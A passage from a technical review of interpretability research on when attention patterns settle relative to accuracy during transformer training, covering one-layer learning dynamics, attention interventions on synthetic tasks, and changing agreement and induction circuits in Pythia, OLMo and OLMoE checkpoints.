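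The order also varied between tasks. On even pairs, the output layer led only briefly during joint training, and attention saturated before the output layer finished learning. On AND, the model had four heads, and training attention alone did about as well as the three-phase plan. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some of the random output weights may have favoured a target symbol from the start, so attention could learn without the output layer being trained first. More heads would make this more likely. With as many heads as symbols, attention might not have to learn at all, because each head could always attend to one symbol and the output layer would only have to select the right head.

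### Changing the relative speed of the two circuits

If attention stops improving once the readout can predict well without sharper attention, slowing the readout should make attention sharper. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this by varying how fast each circuit learned. They trained one-layer models to predict the next token in sequences that mixed informative and uninformative tokens.

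They also varied how the weights were stored. A standard transformer stores the OV circuit in "factorised" form, as a product of two matrices. One can instead train a single "collapsed" matrix. Both versions can compute the same functions, but gradient descent changes them at different rates. A factorised circuit behaves roughly like a collapsed one whose learning rate increases during training.

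Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained versions with each combination of factorised and collapsed circuits until the loss was at most 0.001. All of them predicted confidently, but those with both circuits factorised, as in a standard transformer, often answered correctly with little attention on the informative tokens. Models with a collapsed OV circuit attended to those tokens much more strongly.

To find out why, they trained only the OV circuit, with the share of attention on informative tokens, $\alpha$, fixed at a different value in each run. They gauged how much the model would gain from sharper attention at each stage by measuring how much the loss would fall if $\alpha$ rose by 0.005.

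With a factorised OV circuit, the loss came close to zero even when the share of attention on the informative tokens, $\alpha$, was only 0.2. Sharper attention still reduced the loss for up to about 100 epochs, long enough for $\alpha$ to rise to about 0.4. At 0.4 and above, this benefit soon disappeared, so attention would tend to stabilise there. With a collapsed OV circuit, the loss fell more slowly for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and sharper attention kept reducing it for longer.

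At $\alpha = 0.4$, the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the softmax could still respond strongly to a change in the scores. But the readout had already removed most of the error that would drive such a change. Someone who saw only the flat attention curve could mistake this for saturation.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy also derived equations for a simplified version in which both circuits are collapsed and start at zero, the informative tokens of different classes have perpendicular vectors, and the other tokens average out to zero. Each circuit then reduces to one number, $\mu_{QK}$ for the strength of the attention scores and $\mu_{OV}$ for the strength of the readout. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, their equations can be written as

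$$\frac{d\mu_{OV}}{dt} = \frac{\eta_{OV}}{b(N-1)}\,\alpha\,(1-p)$$

$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{dt} = \frac{\eta_{QK}}{N b^2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}\,(1-p)$$

where $\eta_{OV}$ and $\eta_{QK}$ are the two learning rates, $N$ is the number of classes and $b$ the number of informative tokens in each.

In the equations, $\mu_{OV}$ starts at zero, so the attention scores cannot change until the readout has begun to learn. If attention becomes highly concentrated, $1-\alpha$ is small, which slows changes in the attention scores but not in the readout. If the predictions become accurate, $1-p$ is small, which slows both.

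Until attention saturates, $\mu_{OV}$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1+t)$ and $\mu_{QK}$ in proportion to $(\eta_{QK}/\eta_{OV})\ln^2(1+t)$. The ratio of learning rates therefore affects how sharp attention is by the time the loss is low. In simulations, the loss approached zero with ratios of both 100 and 0.01, but nearly all attention was on the informative tokens at 100, while it stayed close to uniform at 0.01.

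Each sequence in these simulations had 5 informative tokens and 50 others, so 9 per cent of attention went to the informative ones at the start. With five classes, a loss of 0.001 requires $\alpha\mu_{OV}$ to be about 8.3. The readout strength must therefore be about 8.3 if attention is nearly perfect, and about 91 if attention stays at its initial level. A strong readout can make up for weak attention on this task, but not on Han and Ghoshdastidar's, because there the target's share of the attention varies with the length of the string.

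The effect carried over to models trained on real text. Vashisht and Ramaswamy multiplied only the query and key learning rate, by 20 to 100. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the test score of a six-layer model hardly changed, from 56.1 to 56.9, but the share of examples in which a large part of the attention went to the relevant words rose from 12.7 to 43.0 per cent. On a hate-speech dataset, the same share rose from zero to 43.5 per cent in a one-layer model, while test accuracy rose from 55.7 to 56.9 per cent. They measured this after training, so the results show that relative learning speed affects how sharp attention becomes, but not whether attention settles before accuracy does.

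### Which conditions favour each order

The circuit that starts learning first doesn't always finish first. On the even pairs task, for example, the output was ahead at the start, but attention saturated earlier.

The readout is likely to start learning first when the weights begin near zero and an equal average of the input already partly predicts the answer. Attention can start learning before the readout does if random output weights happen to distinguish the relevant tokens, which is more likely with many heads. The biography experiments are consistent with this account, since attention seemed to depend on a little stored content to develop.

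Attention is most likely to settle long before accuracy when one attention pattern serves many different answers, because the readout then has much more to learn. Fast query and key learning can also bring attention close to saturation while many answers are still wrong. A fast-learning readout also makes attention settle early, but it does so by making the predictions accurate, which may leave little accuracy to gain.

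If the answer depends on finding one token and the readout is simple, attention and accuracy should rise at about the same time, as they did when Han and Ghoshdastidar trained attention and the readout together on the single-target task.

### From one layer to a language model

The experiments with three, four and six layers suggest that some of these effects also occur in deeper models, but they do not test the equations in detail. A one-layer model cannot form an ordinary two-head induction circuit or reproduce the later growth of function-vector heads in Pythia. A head in a language model may also be used for many kinds of text, so errors on other text could keep changing it after the model has learned a particular task.

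The timescales do not transfer to language models either. The stages in these small models lasted tens or hundreds of steps, whereas few-shot accuracy in Pythia rose for more than 100,000 steps. The formula for $t_0$ cannot predict when attention will settle in a language model, because it assumes one sequence per step, a single layer and a simple relation between context and answer.

Learning can also happen in stages for reasons unrelated to the division between attention and readout. In *Disentangling Feature Structure*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on factual statements. After 5 epochs its answers were grammatical but mostly wrong, and after 100 most were correct. They attribute this to the data containing two kinds of information, one harder to learn than the other. Their mathematical model keeps the value matrix fixed, so both stages arise within attention.

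## Tasks in which attention and accuracy improve together

When the readout is simple, theory predicts that attention and accuracy rise at about the same time. Researchers have seen this in several controlled tasks. In some of them, they also altered the attention during training, and the model learned much faster or much more slowly. These results are the strongest evidence against a general gap between when heads settle and when accuracy levels off.

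### Following a chain of numbers or letters

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks in which tokens point back to earlier ones. In the number task, letters are followed by numbers, and each number gives the distance back to the next token to visit. In "c f a k 3 4 1 2", the final 2 leads two places back to the 4, which leads four places back to the answer, "f". In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and if the second is a letter, it matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. In "a4 b3 c2 db fc gd", the final "gd" leads to "db", which leads to the answer, "b3". Both examples take two hops, and the training data contained chains of one to four hops.

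A hop in the number task requires a head to find a place in the sequence, while a hop in the letter task requires it to find a symbol. Urrutia and colleagues call a head positional if its attention depends only on where tokens are, and symbolic if it depends only on which tokens they are. To score a head, they swap two tokens and look at the attention weights at those two positions. If $v$ is the pair of weights before the swap, $v'$ the pair afterwards and $\bar{v}$ the original pair in reverse order, then

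$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos(v', v) \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \cos(v', \bar{v})$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average is over many swaps and gives more weight to those that exchange tokens with very different amounts of attention.

Suppose a head gives one token 0.8 of its attention and another 0.1. If the weights stay in place after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.25. If they move with the tokens, the scores are reversed. A head that attends equally to everything scores 1 on both, so both scores start high in an untrained model. Urrutia and colleagues call a head "pure" once one score has settled high and the other low.

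The models had 12 layers, with one head per layer. In both tasks, average test accuracy reached its maximum only when the heads had become pure. The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones.

In the number task, the model learned one-hop sequences first, then those with two, three and four hops. Urrutia and colleagues explain this order by tracing how the trained model finds its answers. In the example above, one layer would copy "f" to the position of the 4, and a later layer would copy it from there to the final 2. Symbolic heads then keep the answer in place until the last layer. Longer chains need more positional heads, and these became pure one after another. In the letter task, the model learned all chain lengths at almost the same time, because every chain depended on the symbolic head in the last layer, which formed after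 the other required heads.

Whether attention seems to settle before accuracy therefore depends on which heads a researcher follows. A researcher who followed only the first positional head could see it settle while average accuracy kept rising, because longer chains needed heads that had not yet formed. The gap disappears when all the heads the task requires are followed. Urrutia and colleagues mark the point of maximum accuracy on their plots of head scores but do not state by how many steps the scores lead or lag it.

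They conclude that heads must be pure for accuracy to reach its maximum. But they trained one model per task and did not intervene on the heads, so their experiment shows that purity accompanied maximum accuracy, not that accuracy required it. They do prove that, in one-layer models, a purely symbolic head cannot perform a hop in the number task and a purely positional head cannot perform one in the letter task. The symbolic head fails because swapping two letters can change the correct answer without changing the model's output. Neither proof rules out a head that is partly symbolic and partly positional.

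They also do not show that purity is sufficient. A head that always attended to the token three places back would be perfectly positional but wrong on most number sequences. Even a head that attended to the right token would need an OV circuit that copied it. Urrutia and colleagues construct one-layer models whose pure heads perform each kind of hop, but this proves only that some pure heads can do so.

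Purity on short sequences doesn't guarantee accuracy on long ones either. The trained number model barely worked on sequences longer than the 17 tokens it was trained on, whereas the letter model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on sequences of up to 850. In the constructed number model, the highest attention score is 1 and exceeds the second highest by at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens. That limit is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100, so even a perfectly positional head becomes less able to single out the right token as sequences get longer.

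### Changing attention during a loss plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) intervened during training to test whether better attention causes the gain in accuracy or only accompanies it.

In Gopalani and Hu's main task, the model receives 16 numbers and must output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For inputs beginning 3, 9, 12, the outputs begin 3, 12, 4. The model had one layer and one head, and they left out the softmax to rule out saturation as a cause of slow learning. The loss still hardly fell for a stretch of training, called a plateau, and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the model learned to copy the first number but otherwise tended to repeat the same output.

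They measured how much of the attention went to the right inputs:

$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of pairs that the task requires. The measure uses absolute values because weights can be negative without a softmax. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved. Attention therefore started to improve only about a hundred steps before the loss dropped, and it had not settled when the loss dropped.

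Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the correct pairs by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 made the model converge faster, whether they began at step 0, 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start made the plateau much longer. This is good evidence that attention affects the timing of the drop. However, these attention weights don't have to sum to 1, so multiplying them also changes the strength of the signal that reaches the readout.

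A second experiment avoids that problem. Gopalani and Hu froze the embeddings and the query and key weights from a fully trained model, then trained the later layers from scratch. The model learned much faster, without a significant plateau. Freezing the trained value and output weights as well made learning only slightly faster. The plateau remained when they instead froze the trained MLP block, or the trained embeddings and output layer, and trained everything else from scratch. In this task, then, the plateau was mainly due to the time needed to learn the right attention pattern, and the model could learn the rest of the readout quickly once it had that pattern.

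### From almost no progress to convergence

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the intervention on two other tasks, this time with softmax attention. In the linear map task, the model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits, so it is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones. The model has to learn which subset determines each output bit.

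Finding most of the bits in a subset doesn't help a model predict their parity. If it has only two of the three relevant bits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. This helps explain why the loss fell in a series of sudden drops when each subset had three bits. Each drop came from the model learning to predict a single output. Around one drop, Baherwani and colleagues found two heads whose attention changed from roughly uniform to concentrated on the right bits within the same short window.

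With eight bits in each subset, the number of possible subsets rises from 560 to 12,870, and a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added a constant to the attention scores of the correct tokens before the softmax, the model converged in under 1,000 steps. They call the task "attention-heavy" because computing the parity is relatively easy once the model attends to the right bits.

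Their other task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change from one row to the next. A cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from earlier rows. The model always needs to look at these three cells in the previous row, but they become harder to find as the rows get longer. With 512 cells per row, models without the bias again made no progress in 10,000 steps, while models with it again learned in under 1,000. With the bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

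After leaving the plateau in this second task, the model still has to learn which rule applies. The number of rules did not affect the length of the plateau, but Baherwani and colleagues expect it to affect how much training the model needs to reach the lowest possible loss. The intervention therefore shows that attention delayed the first progress, but not that the readout was trivial.

### Moving attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints

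Baherwani and colleagues used attention patterns that Pythia models had learned, because ordinary text has no single correct pattern to bias a model towards. They tested the five Pythia sizes that have extra runs with different random seeds. Their short prompts required the model to repeat a sequence, continue a numbered list or work out which of two people a sentence referred to.

For a given prompt, the probability of the correct next token often jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers ran the earlier checkpoint but replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the later one. Patching 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint's OV circuits, MLP blocks and output layer could therefore already use those patterns well. In these cases the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns, whereas in the biography experiments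 the model still had to store most of its facts after it had learned where to attend.

The patching result has limits. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer on the same prompt they used to measure the effect, which biases the result towards a large effect. The attention patterns also partly reflect changes in lower layers, as they did in the biography experiments. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

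Baherwani and colleagues analysed single prompts because the jump came at different steps for different prompts, even within one task. Average accuracy over many prompts could therefore rise gradually even if the model suddenly learned to answer each one.

### A different circuit at each rise in accuracy

A model can also go through several attention patterns while learning to solve a task. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Induction Heads*. Each prompt contained four labeled items, followed by a fifth item whose label the model had to predict. The three tasks assigned labels to items differently. The fifth item did not appear among the first four, so the model had to infer the task instead of copying an answer.

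Their transformer had two attention layers, each with one head, followed by an MLP classifier. Accuracy rose in three phases, and the attention patterns changed at each boundary:

| Accuracy | Attention in the first layer | Attention in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | From the final item to itself | From the final item to itself |
| About 75% | From the final item to the example labels | From the final item to itself |
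| 100% | From each example label to its item | From the final item to the example labels |

In the first phase, the model ignored the examples. Random guessing among the 32 labels would have given an accuracy of about 3 per cent, so the model had already narrowed each answer down to about three candidates, one for each task. It then learned to choose among them using the labels in the prompt, and finally using the pairing of items and labels, which identifies the task. The model had therefore stored much of what it needed before the last circuit formed.

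The close timing alone makes the attention changes an accompaniment to the rises in accuracy. To test the middle circuit more directly, Minegishi and colleagues reduced the number of tasks to two, gave every class of item its own label, and masked the attention so that the model could use only that circuit. A model that ignores the examples then has two candidate labels and is right half the time. If one of the candidates appears in the prompt, it must belong to another item, so the other candidate is correct. With $K$ classes, their formula for the probability that this happens simplifies to $4/(K-1)$, which gives

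$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79 per cent for 8 classes and 56 per cent for 32. The trained models matched these predictions almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence than timing, because the way the circuit works predicts the size of the gain. It doesn't show what made the circuit form when it did.

The visible match between attention and accuracy depends partly on having only one head per layer. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but the attention measures still changed abruptly. One head came to focus only on the final item, while the other developed something close to the full solution. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the underlying circuits changed gradually.

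### Why there is so little gap

The readout in these tasks has to learn a simple operation, such as copying a token, adding two numbers or computing a parity, and it trains on many examples. Gopalani and Hu's task has only 256 possible pairs of numbers, and each training step included 3,840 sums, so the model saw each pair about 15 times per step. A model that learns biographies sees each fact far less often. The controlled tasks also require only a few attention patterns, which every example uses, so completing one pattern can improve many answers at once.

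A mathematical model in Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, shows how attention and the readout can then rise together. In their task, the model sees $T$ random vectors of length $d$ and has to apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. They reduce training to two numbers that start at zero. One is $w$, the strength of the correct transformation in the readout, and the other is $\Delta a$, the lead of the last token's attention score over the others. Early in training, these approximately follow

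$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + \Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T} \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

As in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations, attention cannot change until the readout has begun to learn. Each then speeds up the other, which produces a long plateau followed by a sharp drop in the loss. The time needed to leave the plateau is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

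where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the initial loss that has to disappear. If $d$ is 64 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, doubling the sequence length from 256 to 512 makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had longer plateaus with longer sequences and larger vectors, but the exact relationship was different.

This model also gives reason to doubt that attention alone causes the delay. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by making one particular vector appear more often at the relevant position. Frequently mentioned people had a similar effect in the biography experiments. Helping the readout can therefore make the drop come earlier too. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, by contrast, supplying a trained MLP block made little difference. An intervention on attention can show that attention limits learning in a given task, but it cannot rule out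 that a slow readout is delaying attention.

Attention and accuracy can also develop together when a task requires several attention patterns. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion trained one-layer models to predict a token from three groups of earlier positions, each of which affected the prediction differently. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most informative group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

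At each stage, the model's predictions were close to those of a model that could see only the groups it had learned to use so far. If the model had first found all three groups and only later learned how each affects the next token, its predictions should not have passed through those stages. Yüksel and colleagues conclude that the model learns each attention pattern together with the transformation that turns the attended tokens into a prediction.

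## Stable behaviour over a changing circuit: subject-verb agreement and induction heads

In the controlled tasks, accuracy rose as the necessary attention patterns formed. But a language model keeps training long after it learns a particular skill, and the circuit behind that skill may change. The Pythia models learn to match verbs to their subjects by about step 2,000, but the heads and neurons responsible keep changing for tens of thousands of steps. Induction heads also replace one another, although the evidence that behaviour stays constant is weaker in their case.

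### Agreement is learned by step 2,000

English speakers say "The key to the cabinet is" but "The keys to the cabinet are". To choose the verb, a model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase, and make the matching verb more probable. Yao and colleagues followed this ability in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. In their test sentences, another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", so matching the verb to the nearest noun often gives the wrong answer.

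Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. The model has to prefer the right verb in both, so a model that always prefers singular verbs scores zero. At steps 256 and 512 the models did this, and none reached 2 per cent. By step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens, the median accuracy of the ten seeds was 96.9 per cent, and the worst seed scored 88.5 per cent. By the end of training the median had fallen to 91.7 per cent. Pythia-1B fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent over the same period.

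Behaviour was therefore roughly stable, with a small decline that Yao and colleagues call "somewhat mysterious". The errors at the end come from sentences whose two nouns differ in number, so the model may be matching the verb to the wrong noun.

Accuracy could hide larger changes, so they also measured how strongly the models preferred the right verb. Their agreement gap is the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. The median gap was 3.35 at step 2,000 and 3.39 at the end, so the right verb was typically about 29 times as probable as the wrong one at both points. Unlike accuracy, the gap has no upper limit, so its flatness is better evidence of stable behaviour.

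### Necessity and sufficiency

To find the components responsible, Yao and colleagues used two interventions. They replaced a component's output with its average over many sentences, or with its output on the other sentence of the pair. Let $G_b$ be the model's preference for the verb that fits the original sentence, and $G_s$ its preference for that same verb when it reads the other sentence. In a model that has learned agreement, $G_b$ is positive and $G_s$ negative. If the gap becomes $G_{\text{avg}}$ after averaging and $G_{\text{swap}}$ after the swap, then

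$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

In the final Pythia-1B, $G_b$ is 3.48 and $G_s$ is −3.48. Averaging the output of L13H7 (head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero) reduces the gap to 1.15, a necessity of 67 per cent. Swapping its output moves the gap to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68 per cent. The negative gap means that swapping this one head's output is typically enough to make the model score the wrong verb above the right one.

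The two measures can differ because a head that duplicates another head can have low necessity even if swapping its output has a clear effect. Yao and colleagues ranked heads by the lower of the two scores. Both interventions act on a head's whole output, so a change in score could come from either its attention or its OV circuit.

### Fewer neurons and a different head

Yao and colleagues first examined the MLP neurons that process the subject. They ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much each one supports the right verb, then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons with a necessity and a sufficiency of at least 50 per cent. In Pythia-1B this group had 555 neurons at step 2,000, 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000. It then grew to 41 at step 50,000 and ended at 31. These counts are estimates because the team tested only group sizes that are powers of two and interpolated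 between them. In the eight Pythia-410M runs without serious training disruptions, the group shrank from several hundred neurons to between 6 and 58.

In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 neurons that were important at step 18,000 were still important at the end of training. The attention heads changed more. The table shows the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each of the three main heads.

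| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

At step 2,000, the model already scored 99.0 per cent, but the head that would later carry most of the information contributed almost nothing. L15H7 was the agreement head at that point, but it hardly mattered by the end of training.

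Yao and colleagues also traced how the neurons and heads work together by changing a neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the verb, then repeating this with the path through a particular head blocked. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through L15H7. Later, many acted through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most acted through L13H7. A new head can use a neuron's information without the model having to learn it again, because all later layers can read the neuron's output.

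L15H7 took nearly all its information about number from the subject's position. By the end of training, the new head, L13H7, was also taking some from the preposition, with about half as much effect.

None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. But in four of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the leading head was the same at both steps. In one of those runs, L19H15 scored 89.9 per cent early and 80.7 per cent at the end. Studying only that run's leading head would suggest that the circuit had settled early. Yao and colleagues found no predictable pattern in the changes. In the other six runs, the new leading head was in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

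Two other runs had sudden spikes in their training loss, and their circuits changed even more. In one, the spike came around step 83,000 and did little damage to agreement, yet none of the 12 important neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end. In the other, the spike came around step 123,000, and the model lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it. Only one of its 35 important neurons from step 50,000 was among the 255 at the end. Models can therefore keep or regain the same skill with almost entirely different neurons.

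These histories come from one type of sentence. For the final Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and L13H7. Its sufficiency was 83 per cent on that type and 82 per cent on sentences from Wikipedia, but fell to 42 per cent when they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model must use other components for some sentences, and those may have settled at a different time.

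### Induction heads replace one another

In the Pythia models, average induction scores level off early. But Xu (2026) reports in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that individual heads start and stop acting as induction heads while the average stays flat. This single-author preprint covers one training run for each of three models, with up to ten checkpoints per model. The models are Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

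Xu used random sequences of 256 tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. A head's selectivity for induction is its attention from the second A to B, divided by a baseline for the other positions. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50. If the baseline is the average over the other 255 positions, a selectivity of 50 means that about 16 per cent of the head's attention goes to B, and 172 means about 40 per cent.

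The table compares some of the heads at the checkpoint where Xu first found a circuit (6.3 billion tokens for Pythia) and at the end of training.

| Model | Head | Selectivity at formation | Final selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4H4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | L5H7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia 1B | L7H0 | below 50 | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | L12H8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE | L7H15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | L6H1 | 156 | 1 |
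| OLMoE | L9H8 | 25 | 165 |

Head L4H4 settled early. Its selectivity was 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens, reached 172 by 6.3 billion and never fell below 148 at later checkpoints. But L5H7 had almost the same selectivity at 6.3 billion tokens and later lost most of it, so the scores at that checkpoint did not show which head would stay selective.

Xu compared the early and final circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

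$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It was 0.33 for both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE. Pythia's value fits a circuit of five heads at formation and three at the end, with two heads in both, since that makes six different heads in all and $2/6$ is 0.33. Two of the three final heads were therefore present early. The overlap is only a third because it also counts the early heads that dropped out.

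The same overlap can describe quite different histories. In OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the low value reflects heads that joined later. (The preprint isn't entirely consistent about when. It dates the appearance of induction in OLMo to about 10 billion tokens, but also reports that two of the three final heads passed the threshold by then. With no departures, that would give an overlap of 0.67.)

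The choice of threshold has a limited effect. When Xu varied it from 30 to 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Some heads probably crossed the threshold because of small fluctuations, but a fall from 165 to 3 is much too large to be one. Xu also measured selectivity for randomly chosen positions in Pythia. At five checkpoints, 99 per cent of these values were below about 2, so a threshold of 50 is far above the background.

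Other heads changed later still. Many heads in trained language models become attention sinks, which put a large share of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In Pythia 1B, the share of heads classified as sinks rose from 11 per cent at about 6 billion tokens to 46 per cent at 80 billion and 58 per cent at the end of training. In OLMo, three heads had passed the induction threshold by 23 billion tokens, but the share of sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion. Most of OLMo's heads therefore changed where they attend long after its first induction heads formed. Once a head became a sink, it remained one at every later checkpoint.

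### What happened to the heads that dropped out

A low selectivity score shows that a head no longer attends to B, but the head might still contribute to induction in another way. Xu tested this by removing heads and measuring how often the model's top prediction was B. To check that an effect was specific to these heads, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers.

Three early induction heads in Pythia had become sinks by the end of training. Removing them when they formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end raised it by 0.3 points, no more than expected from removing random heads, so they had stopped contributing to this task. Removing the final circuit, by contrast, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

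Some of OLMoE's former induction heads still contributed to accuracy at the end of training. L6H1's selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. By then it was attending from the second A to the first A, which Xu calls duplicate-token attention. Another head, L3H15, had attended this way at every checkpoint and never scored above 1 for induction. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Removing L10H2, a former induction head that had become a sink, lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

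Xu concludes that the induction threshold misses heads that do part of the induction computation by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. The ablations support this for OLMoE, but how these heads contribute isn't clear, because the usual two-head mechanism doesn't require any head to attend from the current token to its earlier occurrence. The pattern also appeared in only one model, so it could be specific to that run.

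The overlap between early and final circuits may therefore understate how much of the mechanism survived. The Jaccard measure counts a head as lost if it moves from B to the first A, even if it remains useful.

Xu describes the ability to perform induction as stable, but the ablation test is poor evidence for that. At the end of training, the models predicted B correctly only about 4 to 5 per cent of the time. At formation, their accuracy must have been at least 10 per cent, since removing heads lowered it by more than 10 points. Accuracy therefore fell by at least half. One repeated pair among random tokens is also a much harder test than the fully repeated sequences that Şahin and colleagues used. Xu's results are good evidence that individual heads change, but unlike the agreement experiments, they don't show that behaviour stayed constant meanwhile.

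### A stable algorithm, stable averages and changing heads

Two other studies of Pythia seem to support the opposite view. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of that work, the algorithm stayed the same through training, while the circuit's components and size could change.

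This is compatible with the move from L15H7 to L13H7. The steps are the same both early and late in training, although a different head performs one of them: neurons at the subject's position encode whether it is singular or plural, a head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and later components use it to determine the verb's form. Tigges and colleagues described circuits in terms of heads and whole MLP blocks, so they would not have seen the circuit use fewer neurons within a block.

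In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that average attention between types of token stabilises after induction heads form. A token type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October" or "was". For each head, they calculated the average attention that "was" gives to an earlier "October" in a text, and did the same for all other pairs among the 1,000 most common types. They compared these averages across 19 checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

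The averages hardly changed up to step 128, although the loss had fallen by more than three nats by about then. They changed rapidly before and while induction heads formed (roughly steps 1,000 to 2,000), and after that they differed little from one checkpoint to the next. Early learning must therefore have happened mainly outside the attention patterns, in the embeddings, value weights and MLP blocks.

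Adler and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on anything beyond these averages. For the common token types, they replaced each head's output with the output the averages would predict, ignoring the order of the tokens. Up to about step 100, this changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. The loss added by the replacement then rose sharply and was still rising at the end of training. The average patterns had stabilised by then, but the models were relying more and more on attention that depends on the particular text.

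Agreement and induction both need attention of that kind. A head has to attend to the subject, which is "guard" in "The guard near the doctors" but "doctors" in "The doctors near the guard". An average over all texts containing both words mixes these cases, and it also mixes texts in which a token has just been repeated with texts in which it has not. A new agreement head could take over, or one induction head could replace another, without changing such averages much.

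Averaging over heads hides changes too. Adler and colleagues measured similarity for each head and then averaged the results. If similarity fell from 1 to 0 in 10 of 400 heads and stayed at 1 in the rest, the average would fall only to 0.975. Their similarity measure, linear CKA, also ignores overall scale, so a head that strengthens all its existing preferences by the same factor looks unchanged. This may be why the averages looked stable even though heads became more selective throughout the rest of training. A typical head's attention varied between token types by a factor of about 1.5 at the start and more than 20 by the end.

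Neighbouring checkpoints can also look alike when a model changes slowly, even if the change is large by the end of training, as with the spread of attention sinks in Pythia 1B.

The findings are compatible because a model can keep the same algorithm and similar average attention while different heads come to perform a given step. But they come from different model sizes and different tests, and showing how the changes fit together would require making all of these measurements on one training run.

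### A sorting model that changes after it has learned to sort

The heads a language model uses for agreement also process many other kinds of text, and training on that text may explain why they change. Yao and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that an early, diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one. They compare this with grokking, in which a general solution replaces memorised answers, but they have not tested the idea.

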